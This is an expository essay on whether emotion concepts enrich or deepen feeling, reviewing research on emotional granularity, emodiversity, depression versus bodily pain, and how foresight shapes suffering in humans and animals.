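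| Group | What they learn | When they learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concept of *song* | Before the stranger takes the money |
| 2 | The concept of *song* | After responding to the stranger, but before reporting their feelings |
| 3 | Only the rule that people should correct greed without taking revenge | Before the stranger takes the money |

The second group learns about *song* only after everyone has decided how to respond to the stranger. All the participants then report what they felt when the stranger took the money. The third group never learns the concept, so its members describe the feeling in their own words.

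If the concept only describes the feeling, the first two groups should report *song* about equally often, because both have the concept by the time they are asked. The first and third groups should also respond to the stranger in the same way, because both know the rule. If having the concept at the time helps create the feeling, the first group should differ from the second in its reports and from the third in its responses to the stranger.

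People in the first group might still act differently because they have learned how someone who feels *song* is expected to behave. So the researchers should also measure something participants are unlikely to adjust on purpose, such as memory. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026), in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, report that sad people tend to remember the outcomes of a situation better, while angry people tend to remember what the characters in a story were trying to achieve. They propose studying how people's emotion concepts affect what they remember. The researchers could test everyone a week later on what the stranger had wanted and how much money they had lost.

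A short lesson might not change how the brain interprets its signals, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence against constructionism. But some evidence suggests that brief training can work, at least for perception. Gendron and colleagues describe an experiment in which people began to see sharper boundaries between facial expressions after learning arbitrary names for them.

No single measure would show that a new concept changed the feeling, because concepts can change what people remember without changing what they feel, and can change what people say without changing either. But suppose people who learned about *song* beforehand reported a different feeling, responded differently to the stranger and remembered different things a week later, while those who learned only the rule did not. A change in the feeling would then be a simpler explanation than three separate changes.

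## Do more capable minds distinguish more feelings?

The argument that more concepts make experience richer assumes that more sophisticated minds have more of the relevant concepts. If so, we might expect people who reason well or can hold a lot in mind to have more kinds of feeling than others. Nobody has counted the kinds of feeling a person can have, but psychologists have compared measures of emotional granularity, which is how finely someone distinguishes emotions of the same valence, with age, vocabulary and scores on cognitive tests.

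*Unpacking Emotion Differentiation* (Kashdan, Barrett and McKnight, 2015) illustrates how much people differ in distinguishing their emotions with two people's recollections of 11 September 2001. One described a series of specific emotions and a desire to act. The other suggested anger, confusion and fear, then gave up: "I just felt bad on September 11th. Really bad." The first person distinguished more finely between her feelings, at least in how she talked about them.

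### Measuring granularity

Most researchers repeatedly ask people to rate how strongly they feel each of several emotions, rather than scoring descriptions like these. Nook (2021) explains the reasoning in *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health*. Someone who feels only good or bad will rate anger, sadness and fear all high on a bad day and all lower on a better one, while someone who distinguishes these emotions will give different patterns of ratings on different days. So if a person's ratings of different emotions rise and fall together, that person has low granularity.

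Suppose Alice and Ben rate their anger, sadness and fear from 0 to 10 on four evenings:

| Evening | Alice: anger, sadness, fear | Ben: anger, sadness, fear |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8, 8, 7 | 9, 4, 5 |
| Tuesday | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 6, 4 |
| Wednesday | 5, 5, 6 | 4, 4, 7 |
| Thursday | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both have an average rating of 4. But Alice's evenings differ mainly in how bad they were, while Ben was mostly angry on Monday, sad on Tuesday and afraid on Wednesday. The usual way to express this difference is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

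ICC = (MS_occasions − MS_error) / MS_occasions

MS stands for "mean square", a measure of variation. MS_occasions is large if some evenings were much worse than others overall. Alice's evening averages are 7.67, 1.67, 5.33 and 1.33, which gives an MS_occasions of 27.78. Ben's are 6, 4, 5 and 1, which gives 14. MS_error is the variation that remains after allowing for how bad each evening was and how high each emotion usually is. It is only 0.44 for Alice, whose three ratings almost always rise and fall together, and 4.58 for Ben.

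Alice's ICC is therefore (27.78 − 0.44) / 27.78 = 0.98, and Ben's is (14 − 4.58) / 14 = 0.67. A high ICC means low granularity, so researchers usually reverse the score. Subtracting each ICC from 1 gives Alice a granularity of 0.02 and Ben 0.33. Researchers tend to calculate separate scores for pleasant and unpleasant emotions, because otherwise someone who could only tell good feelings from bad ones would get a fairly high granularity score.

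The ICC doesn't measure how strong the feelings are. If Alice halved all her ratings, both mean squares would fall to a quarter of their size and her ICC would still be 0.98.

A person's granularity score depends partly on what kind of week she has had. Suppose Ben's evenings had differed only half as much in how bad they were overall, while the mix of emotions on each evening stayed the same. His MS_occasions would be 3.5, which is less than his MS_error, so his ICC would be negative. Negative values have no clear meaning, and according to *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity* (Schmitt, Karbach and colleagues, 2025), some earlier studies had to exclude people who had them. So a steadier week can raise someone's score, or even remove her from the data, without her distinguishing her emotions any better.

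### Tests of memory and self-control

Granularity may depend on cognitive ability, because telling similar feelings apart plausibly requires several mental skills. For example, a woman whose manager has just corrected her in front of a client may have to keep several things in mind at once to recognise that she feels humiliated, including her hot face and the client's expression. She may also have to hold back the first word that occurs to her, "angry", and switch to one that fits better. Psychologists call these abilities working memory, inhibition and shifting, and group them as executive functions.

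Schmitt and colleagues tested whether people who are better at holding information in memory, ignoring distractions and switching between rules also distinguish more finely between their feelings. They gave 371 people, 218 of whom had chronic pain, six tasks on their home computers, two for each ability. In one, participants memorised the order in which pictures of animals appeared while judging whether each animal was upside down. In another, they had to identify a letter that flashed briefly on the opposite side of the screen from a distracting signal. In a third, they sorted cards by a rule they had to work out, which changed once they had mastered it.

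Then, five times a day for 14 days, the participants rated on their phones how strongly they had felt each of 15 negative and 12 positive emotions in the past two hours. They completed about three-quarters of these surveys. Their average score corresponds to an ICC of about 0.86 for both negative and positive emotions, roughly midway between Alice and Ben.

The researchers had predicted that people with better executive functions would be more granular. The correlation was −0.03 for both negative and positive emotions. The sample was large enough to make a substantial positive correlation unlikely, and the data supported a correlation below 0.20 over a larger one by a factor of more than a hundred. No single task predicted granularity much better than the six together. The result was the same for broad distinctions, such as between sadness and shame, and fine ones, such as between feeling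 sad and feeling downhearted.

By contrast, an unpublished study by Barrett and colleagues had found that people who did better on several working memory tasks distinguished their negative emotions more finely. Schmitt and colleagues knew of no other study that had directly compared granularity with cognitive tests. Their own study deserves more weight because they published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data, and they measured more abilities.

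Brain research gives some indirect support to the earlier finding. Lukic, Kosik and colleagues (2023), in *Higher emotional granularity relates to greater inferior frontal cortex cortical thickness*, studied 58 healthy adults aged 62 to 84, who rated 13 emotions every day for eight weeks. More granular people had a thicker cortex in a frontal region that helps people select among concepts, but not in the regions most associated with storing them. Perhaps granularity depends less on how many emotion concepts people have than on how they choose among them. But cortical thickness is a poor substitute for a test of what a region does, and Schmitt and colleagues did not find the expected link when they gave people such tests.

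The tests may have measured the wrong kind of control. Remembering the order of cartoon horses and pigs is an unemotional task, and someone who does it well may still be unable to think clearly when her manager humiliates her. Schmitt and colleagues suggest repeating the study with emotional faces, or with rewards at stake. They also point out that ticking words on a list takes less thought than coming up with one's own.

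*In the grip of pain* (2026), a later analysis of what appear to be the same 218 people with chronic pain, looked at how granularity changes from moment to moment. It reports that people distinguished their emotions less finely when their pain was worse than usual, and that good executive functions did not protect them. After the researchers allowed for how strong the emotions were, the link with pain held only for positive emotions. People don't lose a concept such as gratitude when their pain gets worse and regain it when the pain eases, so if granularity can change that quickly, it can't simply be a measure of how many concepts someone has.

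None of this shows that general intelligence is irrelevant, because executive functions are only part of intelligence and don't include knowledge. Nook points out that people who reason better or know more words may well find it easier to describe their feelings precisely, and that researchers had not tested whether this explains differences in granularity between children of different ages.

### Feeling several things at a sad film

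A different sort of study suggests that people with weaker working memory may have more feelings at once. In *Executive Functioning and Nontarget Emotions in Late Life*, Stephens, Rompilla and colleagues showed 129 healthy adults aged 64 to 83 film clips that were either sad or meant to inspire awe. They describe a sad scene in which a doctor tells a woman that her husband is badly injured and her two daughters are dead. Most viewers feel sad, but some might also be frightened by the phone call that summons the woman to the hospital, or grateful that she isn't alone when she hears the news.

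After each clip, participants rated 12 emotions. Those with weaker working memory reported more of the emotions that the clips were not designed to cause. During the sad clips, for example, they reported more happiness, calm, gratitude and awe, but no less sadness. The relationships were modest, and the one for unpleasant emotions other than sadness during the sad clips was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and several other factors.

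Stephens and colleagues think working memory helps people pick out what matters in a scene, so people with weaker working memory also respond to less important details. Other psychologists had predicted that better working memory would make mixed emotions more likely, because feeling two opposite emotions about the same event seems to require holding two perspectives on it in mind.

On the first interpretation, the viewers who felt gratitude as well as sadness had missed the point of the scene. But if richness is the number of feelings a mind can have at once, which Birch calls bandwidth, their experience was richer. Or they may have felt much the same as everyone else but filled in the scales less selectively.

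### Why teenagers score lower than children

In *The Nonlinear Development of Emotion Differentiation*, Nook, Sasse and colleagues (2018) found that granularity declined from childhood to a low point at nearly 16 and then seemed to rise. The decline is surprising because children's emotion concepts become more refined as they grow up. The researchers showed 20 unpleasant pictures to 143 people aged 5 to 25 and asked how angry, disgusted, sad, scared and upset each picture made them feel. The evidence for the decline was strong, but the evidence for the later rise was weaker and depended on which statistical test they used.

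Part of the explanation is how children use the scales. A six-year-old who sees a snarling dog will often say that she is very scared and not at all angry, sad or disgusted. Older children report more of a mixture. Younger children's tendency to report one emotion at a time accounted for about a third of the decline. Nook describes young children's emotional experiences as "differentiated but sparse" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Emotions Are Murkier, Less Distinct in Adolescence*. Adolescents begin to feel several emotions together but don't yet separate them well, while adults can feel several together and tell them apart.

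Nook and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary participants. One rates a single emotion at 100 and the other four at 0, with a different emotion at 100 from picture to picture. The other participant rates a single emotion at 0 and the other four at 100, and the emotion at 0 also changes. They have identical granularity scores, although one feels one emotion at a time and the other feels four. So even if we trust the ratings completely, the score doesn't measure how much a person is feeling at any moment.

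We can learn little from the study about children who lack emotion concepts, because the researchers had to exclude 30 people, most of them young children, who could not explain all five words. The children who remained already had the concepts, at least well enough to define them.

Nook describes another study, in which 233 adolescents aged 14 to 17 rated their emotions four times a day for a week. Their granularity for negative emotions also declined with age, but their tendency to report one emotion at a time did not, so something else must have caused the decline in that age range. In studies of old age, older adults are sometimes more granular than younger ones, sometimes less, and sometimes about the same.

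It isn't clear why children report one emotion at a time. They may believe that people can't feel two emotions at once, or they may really feel only one at a time. Only in the second case would their feelings, and not just their reports, become more complicated as they grow up.

### Knowing the words

Emotion vocabulary is a more direct measure of emotion concepts than card-sorting is. *Links Between Emotion Word, Usage, Understanding, Accuracy, and Emotion Dysregulation* (Fugate, Gendron and Hoemann, 2024) combined data from six studies. Participants said how often they used precise emotion words and how well they understood them, then tried to pick the correct definition of each. People who understood the words better had less difficulty managing their emotions, even after controlling for how granular they said they were. Knowing the words therefore seems to be different from being granular,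 or at least from thinking that one is.

Nobody in these studies had to feel anything, and managing emotions well is no sign of having more kinds of them.

A large emotion vocabulary may not help unless it comes with understanding. *Emotion-specific vocabulary is associated with preschoolers' emotion knowledge and behavioral emotion regulation* describes a game in which young children tried to hide from an onlooker whether they were winning. Among children who had only a shallow grasp of emotion words, those who knew more of them tended to be slightly worse at hiding their pleasure. The effect was only marginally significant, but it fits the idea that children can learn a word for an emotion before they can distinguish it from similar ones, as when a four-year-old calls every bad mood "frustrated".

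The linguist Augustyn (2026), in *Emotional granularity*, objects to ranking people by how refined their emotion words are. Augustyn argues that such rankings revive theories, long discredited among linguists, that treated the speech of some social groups as deficient. What people mean also depends on their situation and their past, and a list of words in a laboratory leaves both out. A fisherman who says only that he hasn't been right since his brother drowned may be telling his family something exact, but a scheme that rewards "disappointed" over "bad" would give him no credit for precision. The objection leaves open whether he feels as many kinds of emotion as a novelist does, but it shows that we can't find out by comparing their vocabularies.

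### Teaching people to be more granular

If concepts make people more granular, teaching them emotion concepts should raise their scores. *From Knowledge to Differentiation* (Vedernikova, Kuppens and Erbas, 2021) tested this with 120 adults. Half of them studied 12 emotions over five days. At first they studied three a day, reading what each emotion is and when people tend to feel it, looking at pictures, and thinking of situations that might make them feel it. On the last day they learned how emotions such as fear and anxiety differ. The other half studied countries and continents in the same format.

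Before and after the course, everyone read short descriptions of everyday events and rated how strongly they would feel each emotion. Granularity for negative emotions rose among those who had studied emotions, with the ICC, which is lower when granularity is higher, falling from roughly 0.88 to 0.82. It did not change among those who had studied geography. A month later, the first group had lost some of the gain but was still ahead. Granularity for positive emotions rose a little in both groups, so the researchers could not attribute that increase to the course.

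This is the best evidence that learning about emotions causes people to distinguish them more finely. But the course covered the same 12 emotions that participants had to rate, and it told them which situations go with which emotion. Someone who has just read that guilt follows from harming another person knows what to answer about a story in which she forgets a friend's birthday. The participants were also imagining how they would feel, so someone could do better at the task without feeling anything different when she actually forgets a birthday.

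Emotional granularity can rise without instruction. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021), in *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment*, followed 50 healthy adults for about 14 days of eight hours each. The participants wore sensors, and a phone prompted them to report their feelings when their heart rate changed while they were sitting or standing still. In the evening they described what had been happening at each of these moments and rated it on 18 emotion words. Their granularity increased over the study, and the increase was larger in people who had answered more prompts each day.

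These people presumably already knew words like "sad" and "proud". They may have become more granular because they were paying more attention to their feelings, or because they had grown used to the scales and used them more selectively. Vedernikova and colleagues mention a mindfulness course that also raised granularity, for both positive and negative emotions, which makes the attention explanation more plausible. Either way, the participants were probably making better use of concepts they already had.

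### Granular people and strong feelings

Since the formula for granularity doesn't include the strength of feelings, more granular people could have stronger feelings, weaker ones, or neither. Lukic and colleagues found no clear relationship between granularity and average intensity in their 58 older adults, with a correlation of 0.10 that was far from statistically significant. They combined pleasant and unpleasant emotions in a single score, so the result doesn't rule out opposite relationships for the two. In the study of children and young adults, granularity for negative emotions wasn't significantly related to intensity either.

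*Emotion Differentiation in Adolescents* (Lo, Verhagen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger analysis, found that the answer depends on whether one compares people or moments. It combined five studies in which about 750 people aged 11 to 25 rated their emotions five or ten times a day. More granular people had less negative emotion on average. An adolescent whose average negative emotion was one point higher on a ten-point scale tended to score 0.24 lower on granularity, where a typical difference between adolescents was about 0.8.

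The comparison between moments showed the opposite pattern. When an adolescent was more granular than usual, she tended to feel slightly more negative emotion and slightly less positive emotion at the next survey. The rise in negative emotion was tiny, about 0.04 points on the ten-point scale when her granularity was one standard deviation above her own average.

Lo and colleagues suggest that working out what one feels takes unpleasant effort, and it may also require people to attend to feelings they would otherwise ignore. They cite an experiment in which students who were afraid of spiders put their feelings into words. The students' bodies reacted less fearfully and they came closer to the spiders, but only after a week. So naming a feeling might make someone feel slightly worse at first and better later, although the adolescents' ratings alone can't show that one caused the other.

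The difference between people is hard to interpret because these studies measure intensity by averaging over all the emotions on the list. Suppose two patients are equally terrified of the dentist. One rates her fear at 9 and her anger and sadness at 0, so her average is 3. The other rates all three at 9, so his average is 9. He scores much higher on intensity and much lower on granularity, but we know only that he didn't separate the three emotions. Nook similarly suggests that people with low granularity may start from their strongest emotion and give similar ratings to the rest.

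Granularity overlaps considerably with average negative emotion. In a study of 1,777 people that Nook describes, granularity accounted for about 4% of the differences in psychological well-being, but only 0.5% once the researchers controlled for average negative emotion. Some of the advantage that psychologists attribute to granularity may therefore come from feeling bad less often.

These averages don't measure how strong a person's feelings can get. Alice and Ben have the same average, but Ben's strongest feeling was a 9 and Alice's was an 8. To learn whether people who make finer distinctions between feelings also feel a wider range of intensity, researchers would have to compare people's worst and best moments, which may be rare.

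### Emodiversity

Granularity measures whether a person's emotions vary independently. Some psychologists are more interested in how many emotions a person has and how evenly they occur, which Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues called emodiversity. They proposed to measure it like biodiversity, which is greater when a forest has many species and no single one dominates. *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?* contrasts having a broad range of emotions (emodiversity) with making fine distinctions among them (granularity).

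The formula is the one that information theorists use for entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is one emotion's share of the person's total. To calculate H, researchers multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. If anger makes up 80% of someone's negative emotion and sadness and fear 10% each, H is 0.64. If the three are equal, H is 1.10, the highest possible value for three emotions. Adding emotions to the list raises the maximum.

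Over the four evenings, Alice's ratings add up to 16 for anger, 16 for sadness and 16 for fear. Ben's add up to 16, 15 and 17. Both emodiversity scores round to 1.10, though Alice's is slightly higher. The formula uses only the totals, so the score doesn't reflect that Alice's three emotions nearly always came together. Someone who feels a single kind of misery, and reports it as anger, sadness and fear, can have the maximum score.

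The first study of emodiversity reported that people with more diverse emotions, both positive and negative, had better mental and physical health, even after accounting for how much positive and negative emotion they felt. The idea, as *Emodiversity Among U.S. Emerging Adults* explains it, is that someone who feels sad, irritable, bored and afraid has a more fulfilling experience than someone who feels only angry. But few people would choose to feel those four emotions for the sake of variety, and the paper acknowledges that the case for diversity is less straightforward when the emotions are negative. Even if emodiversity is good for people's health, that doesn't show that their experience is richer in any other sense.

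According to *Associations between caregiver‐adolescent emodiversity and internalizing symptoms*, Nicholas Brown and James Coyne questioned whether entropy is an appropriate statistic for measuring emotional diversity, and Quoidbach and colleagues replied. The concern is understandable because entropy was designed for things that can be counted. It works well enough in *Entropy-Based Analysis of Emotional Dynamics in Doctor–Patient Co-Decision in Primary Care*, which takes emotion labels from the text of consultations and calculates the proportion belonging to each emotion. But a person who rates her joy at 4 and her pride at 2 hasn't had twice as many joys as prides, and she may not even mean that she felt twice as much joy.

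Adjusting the ratings can make things worse. *Alterations in Emotional Diversity Correspond With Increased Severity of Attenuated Positive and Negative Symptoms* describes a version in which people rate 18 emotions from 0 to 4. Before calculating the shares, the researchers shift the ratings to run from −2 to 2 and apply a logistic transformation. The standard form of this transformation turns "not at all" into about 0.12 instead of zero, so someone who never felt contempt would still have a share of it. Someone who answered "not at all" to all 18 questions would have equal shares of every emotion, and so get the highest possible diversity score.

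### What a list of words leaves out

A person's emotional repertoire is the set of distinct kinds of emotion she can feel. Researchers measure both granularity and emodiversity with a list of emotions they have written, and nobody can score for an emotion that isn't on it. The 15 negative words that Schmitt and colleagues used fall into five groups of three, such as "ashamed", "humiliated" and "disgraced". The studies that Lo and colleagues combined used between four and six negative words each. Someone who could feel six kinds of unpleasant emotion and someone who could feel thirty would answer the same few questions and might well get the same score. An Ifaluk speaker who felt *song* would have to call it anger or leave it out.

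One remedy is to let people describe their emotions in their own words. *Using Freely Generated Labels Instead of Rating Scales to Assess Emotion in Everyday Life* describes a study that did this because fixed terms may not represent how people usually describe their experiences. But free descriptions and rating scales don't seem to measure the same thing. Nook reports that when researchers scored how specific people's own descriptions were, the scores were unrelated to granularity as measured by the ICC. Counting people's own words could also underestimate someone like Augustyn's fisherman, whose few words may stand for more than they seem to.

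Even a perfect record of what someone felt would depend on what happened to her while it was kept. Most people don't lose anyone they love in a given two weeks, so two weeks of ratings will rarely include grief, and they may not include dread of death or deep shame. A woman who has never been bereaved can presumably still grieve. To find out everything she can feel, researchers would need to know what she would feel in situations that they can't ethically create and that she may never be in.

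Young children and animals can't give even the ordinary ratings. Researchers can test whether a baby distinguishes a happy face from a sad one, but Nook points out that this isn't the same as distinguishing her own happiness from her own sadness. He calls measuring emotional experience in those who can't speak "a puzzle in need of a solution".

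## Do concepts deepen feelings or only add kinds?

A month after Dan's death, Ruth shuts her finger in a car door. For a minute or two the pain is more intense than anything she has felt since the funeral, but by supper she has forgotten it. Few people would call the pain deeper than her grief.

Concepts could add to a person's emotional repertoire without making her feelings any deeper. Whether they do both depends partly on what depth is.

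### What makes a feeling deep

Three things other than intensity seem to make Ruth's grief deeper than the pain in her finger. It lasts for months. It affects her outlook broadly, changing how she sees Thursdays, holidays and growing old. And it concerns someone who matters a great deal to her.

In grief these usually go together, but they don't have to. A football supporter can despair for a whole evening over a missed penalty while admitting that it doesn't matter much. A man who wakes up gloomy may find everything dreary until lunchtime without being gloomy about anything. A mother's love for her son lasts for decades and shapes most of her plans, yet on an ordinary afternoon she may hardly feel it.

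Concepts can help a feeling last, because someone who can think about a loss can feel it again when nothing around her has changed. But suffering can also last because the situation doesn't change. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, treats pain as an acute state and contrasts it with longer-lasting emotions such as grief and fear. Some of the clearest examples of lasting distress in animals involve frustration. Pigs on bare concrete keep trying to root and build nests, and hurt their noses. They can be frustrated day after day without a concept of the future, because the concrete is still there. Animals whose frustration continues may develop compulsive, repetitive movements.

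Concepts probably make more difference to how much else a feeling affects. Because Ruth understands that Dan has gone for good, his death changes how she sees a future trip and her own old age. A frustrated pig may behave differently all day, but it is hard to see how its frustration could change its view of next year.

Importance is harder to compare. People can care about things that animals can't conceive of, such as their reputation after death, but that doesn't mean they care more. A rat's pups may matter to her as much as anything can matter to a rat.

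A feeling that lasts can also outweigh a much stronger one. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* treats the value of an experience as its intensity multiplied by its duration. Suppose the pain in Ruth's finger has an intensity of −80 and lasts two minutes, giving a value of −160. If her grief averages only −10 for two hours a day over a year, its value is −10 × 120 × 365 = −438,000. Concepts could therefore make a life far worse, or far better, without producing any feeling as strong as the pain of a crushed finger.

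So if depth includes duration and spread, concepts very likely deepen some feelings. Whether they also make feelings more intense is more controversial.

### Two routes to stronger feelings

Rethink Priorities describes two ways a greater variety of emotions could widen a mind's intensity range, the distance between its worst and best feelings. Some emotions might be more intense than any bodily pain or pleasure. Others might be less intense but combine with bodily feelings to produce something stronger than either.

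Suppose the worst pain a mind can feel is −100, and the mind then gains an emotion that is never worse than −60. Whether the mind's worst possible experience gets worse depends on how feelings combine. They might add up, or the stronger feeling might block the weaker one.

| What the mind feels | If feelings add | If the stronger crowds out the weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain alone | −100 | −100 |
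| Worst pain with the new emotion | −160 | −100 |
| Headache alone | −30 | −30 |
| Headache with the new emotion | −90 | −60 |

The mind's limit falls from −100 to −160 if feelings add, but stays at −100 if the stronger feeling crowds out the weaker one. An emotion of −120 would lower the limit in either case, because it would be worse than the worst pain by itself.

The headache example shows why the limit may not matter most. Rethink Priorities distinguishes the range of feelings possible for an animal from the range common for its species. Even if agony prevents any other feeling, most pains are milder. A mind that often has headaches and never has kidney stones would suffer more after gaining the emotion, although its worst possible feeling would be the same.

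The same reasoning applies to pleasure. Many of the experiences people rate most highly involve love, and a creature that couldn't love anyone might never feel as good as a parent holding a newborn. But pleasant emotions can also offset pain. The mind in the table could gain hope, at +20, and feel it during its worst pain. If feelings add, the total would then be −80. New emotions can therefore widen the range of feelings a mind can have while making its usual suffering milder.

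Research on people suggests that neither simple rule is right. According to a review that Rethink Priorities quotes, negative emotions generally increase pain and positive ones reduce it, so emotions can change how much a pain hurts as well as add another feeling to it. But intense, acute stress can make people and animals less sensitive to pain.

People tend to judge pain more severe when they regard it as unjust, which is better evidence for the link with concepts. A woman whose back hurts because her employer ignored a broken lift may suffer more than one who hurt her back gardening, and only someone with some idea of injustice could suffer more for that reason. McParland and Eccleston, who studied this, say their data don't establish cause and effect. People in severe pain may also be more inclined to look for someone to blame.

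### Depression and extreme pain

Rethink Priorities relies mainly on studies of depression to show that emotions can be worse than bodily pain. One of these is *Which health conditions cause the most unhappiness?* (2011), in which Graham, Higuera and Lora used data from Latin America. Rethink Priorities reports that people with severe depression in this study lost about 80% of their well-being on average, nearly twice as much as people in extreme pain. In summarising their results, Graham, Higuera and Lora group pain with anxiety and say that both have stronger effects than physical problems. They suggest that people adapt better to a single shock than to constant uncertainty.

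Another of the studies, by Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe, appears to use the same American survey as Dolan's *Using Happiness to Value Health* (2011). In the survey, 1,173 people said how satisfied they were with their lives and how strongly they had felt each of ten feelings the day before. They also described their health on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Dolan estimated how much lower people with each problem scored on life satisfaction and on the previous day's feelings, both measured from 0 to 1, after allowing for their other problems and for factors such as income and age.

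| Problem | Life satisfaction | Feelings yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain or discomfort | −0.021 | −0.047 |
| Extreme pain or discomfort | −0.047 | −0.117 |
| Moderate anxiety or depression | −0.134 | −0.182 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | −0.280 | −0.388 |

Even moderate anxiety or depression was associated with lower scores than extreme pain was. But only 2.6% of the sample (about 30 people) reported extreme pain and 2.1% (about 25) reported extreme anxiety or depression, and estimates based on so few people can be badly wrong. In the same analysis, people confined to bed appeared to be more satisfied with their lives, which Dolan attributes to how few of them there were.

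The second column is also partly circular. Three of the ten feelings were "sad", "depressed" and "worried", so anyone who felt depressed got a lower score by definition. Rand-Hendriksen and Augestad (2013), in *EQ-5D and Subjective Well-Being*, see this kind of overlap as a problem for studies that use well-being to value health. Life satisfaction is less obviously circular, but a depressed person may judge her life more harshly than she would at other times.

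Dolan's British data come from a much larger survey, with 27,865 sets of answers from 19,230 people. Some people answered in both 1999 and 2004, so each person's answers could be compared over time. In this comparison, people's life satisfaction was 0.145 lower when their mental health was at its worst level than when they had no such problems. The difference for the worst level of pain was 0.048, about a third as large. The mental health gap was larger, at 0.214, in an analysis that also compared different people with one another, but part of that gap may reflect lasting traits such as personality.

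In *Exploring the relationship between two health state classification systems and happiness*, Mukuria and Brazier (2011) found a still larger difference among Cardiff hospital patients. They analysed 15,184 responses to a question about how much of the past four weeks the patient had been happy. Compared with patients who had no pain, those in extreme pain had about 0.64 times the odds of reporting a higher level of happiness. For extreme anxiety or depression compared with none, the figure was 0.04.

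The patients reported how often they were happy, not how bad they felt at their worst. Someone with severe depression may feel moderately bad all day, while someone with a kidney stone may have hours of agony and then a pleasant evening. The depressed patient would report being happy less often, even if nothing she felt was as bad as the kidney stone. The American and British surveys have a similar limitation, because people summed up a day or a whole life. All these studies are better evidence about how long suffering lasts and how far it spreads than about how intense it gets.

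The method may also understate the harm pain does. The researchers compared people whose other problems were equal, so they did not count the harm pain did indirectly. If a man's pain keeps him at home and he becomes depressed, much of his unhappiness counts as an effect of depression. Mukuria and Brazier's study shows how misleading such comparisons can be. On a second health questionnaire, patients with worse physical functioning had higher odds of being happy once the researchers had allowed for everything else, even though poor physical functioning taken alone went with less happiness.

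Members of the public give a different answer when researchers ask them to imagine being ill. When asked how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a condition, they treat pain as at least as bad as poor mental health. Dolan thinks they greatly overestimate how much attention they would pay to a physical problem. People who imagine walking with a cane expect to think about it, but those who use one soon stop noticing it. This explanation works well for canes but is less convincing for extreme pain, which is very hard to ignore.

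### Whether depression needs concepts

The claim that severe depression is worse than any bodily pain supports the argument about concepts only if depression depends on concepts. Rethink Priorities lists three components of depression: sadness, a loss of interest in things that used to be rewarding, and learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape even when it can. Researchers have found behaviour resembling each of these in other animals.

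Experimenters shook fruit flies, which are very simple animals, for several days. The flies had no way to stop the vibrations. They moved less of their own accord and consumed much less of a sweet substance that flies normally like, but their reflexes did not change. This doesn't show that the flies felt anything. If they did, their loss of interest in sweetness probably didn't require the concept of a hopeless future.

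People with depression often think that they are worthless or that nothing will ever improve, which they couldn't think without concepts. These thoughts may be what makes human depression so terrible, or they may be the way a concept-using mind makes sense of a state that a dog could also be in. We can't tell which from the surveys, because everyone who answered them had the concepts. They also combined anxiety and depression in a single question, so an answer of "extreme" might have come from someone who was terrified but not depressed.

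Losing interest in pleasure also narrows the intensity range. If a woman's feelings used to run from −50 to +50 and depression removes everything above zero, her average falls sharply, but her worst feeling is no worse than before, so her range over that period has shrunk. A depressed person's low well-being is therefore compatible with the idea that depression narrows experience rather than adding a new extreme.

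### Foresight and memory

The philosopher Sahar Akhtar argues that pain may often be worse for an animal that has no sense of time. A woman having a tooth filled knows that the procedure will be over in twenty minutes and will save the tooth. She remembers feeling fine this morning and can think about her holiday. If an animal can do none of this, it cannot, in Akhtar's words, "get outside of" its present state, and the pain fills its whole experience because the animal has nothing to compare the pain with.

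The animal welfare scientist Donald Broom similarly argues that fish may suffer more than people from some pains, because people can tell themselves that the pain will not last. According to Rethink Priorities, researchers have found that people who are better at ignoring irrelevant information are less sensitive to pain in experiments. The researchers measured how well people ignored distractions in general, which makes it less likely that the link arises because mild pains are easier to ignore.

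Others think foresight makes suffering worse. The philosophers Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl suggest that mice may not be able to suffer as much as humans because they can't remember and anticipate suffering to the same extent. A man who gets migraines may dread the next one on days when his head doesn't hurt, while a mouse with the same condition might suffer only during the attacks.

These arguments are compatible, because news about the future can be good or bad. Suppose two patients have the same back pain, at −40. A doctor tells one that it will be gone by Friday and the other that it is permanent. Both understand the doctor using the same concepts, but one is relieved and the other despairs. A dog with the same injury would feel neither the relief nor the despair. James Yeates, who reviewed the evidence on cognition and pain, concluded that the ability to form beliefs about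 pain may help animals whose pain is predictable, controllable and temporary, and harm those whose pain is none of these. He found no overall tendency for more cognition to mean more or less pain.

In an experiment by Rhudy and Meagher that Rethink Priorities cites, people expected to receive an electric shock. While they waited, those who had already felt the shock became less sensitive to pain, and those who hadn't became more sensitive. Both groups expected a shock, so anticipation alone can't explain the difference. Memory may have mattered because people who had felt the shock knew how bad it would be.

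Akhtar also suggests that moderately sophisticated minds may suffer most. Suppose three minds each feel a pain of −50. A mind that lives entirely in the present feels only that pain. A mind that can foresee more pain, but not its end, also feels dread at −20, for a total of −70 if feelings add. The most sophisticated mind can foresee the end as well and gets +30 from the thought of relief, so it suffers least, at −40. Akhtar doesn't say which animals are moderately sophisticated, but Rethink Priorities thinks many birds and mammals might be.

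If that is right, comparing people with mice or fish won't show the general effect of adding concepts. A concept of the future could make suffering worse until the mind acquires a concept of an ending.

### Naming a feeling and finding a reason for it

Reinterpreting a feeling can weaken it. A person who gets a flu jab knows what it is for, so the prick may bother her less. A dog that gets an injection may feel both the prick and alarm that someone it trusts is hurting it. Rethink Priorities points out that understanding can remove an unpleasant emotion as well as add a pleasant one, such as gladness at being protected from flu.

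But a person who can find good reasons for pain can also notice when there are none. The person who accepts the flu jab calmly may be outraged if the nurse gives her the wrong injection and she needs another. A mistaken injection would upset the dog no more than a useful one.

Putting feelings into words also has mixed effects, at least in the short term. In the spider experiment, the benefits of naming appeared only after a week. Lo and colleagues describe a study in which students explored their emotions about upsetting experiences and wrote about them, and their negative emotions rose immediately. Psychotherapists have found that helping clients distinguish their emotions can make the unpleasant ones more intense during a session.

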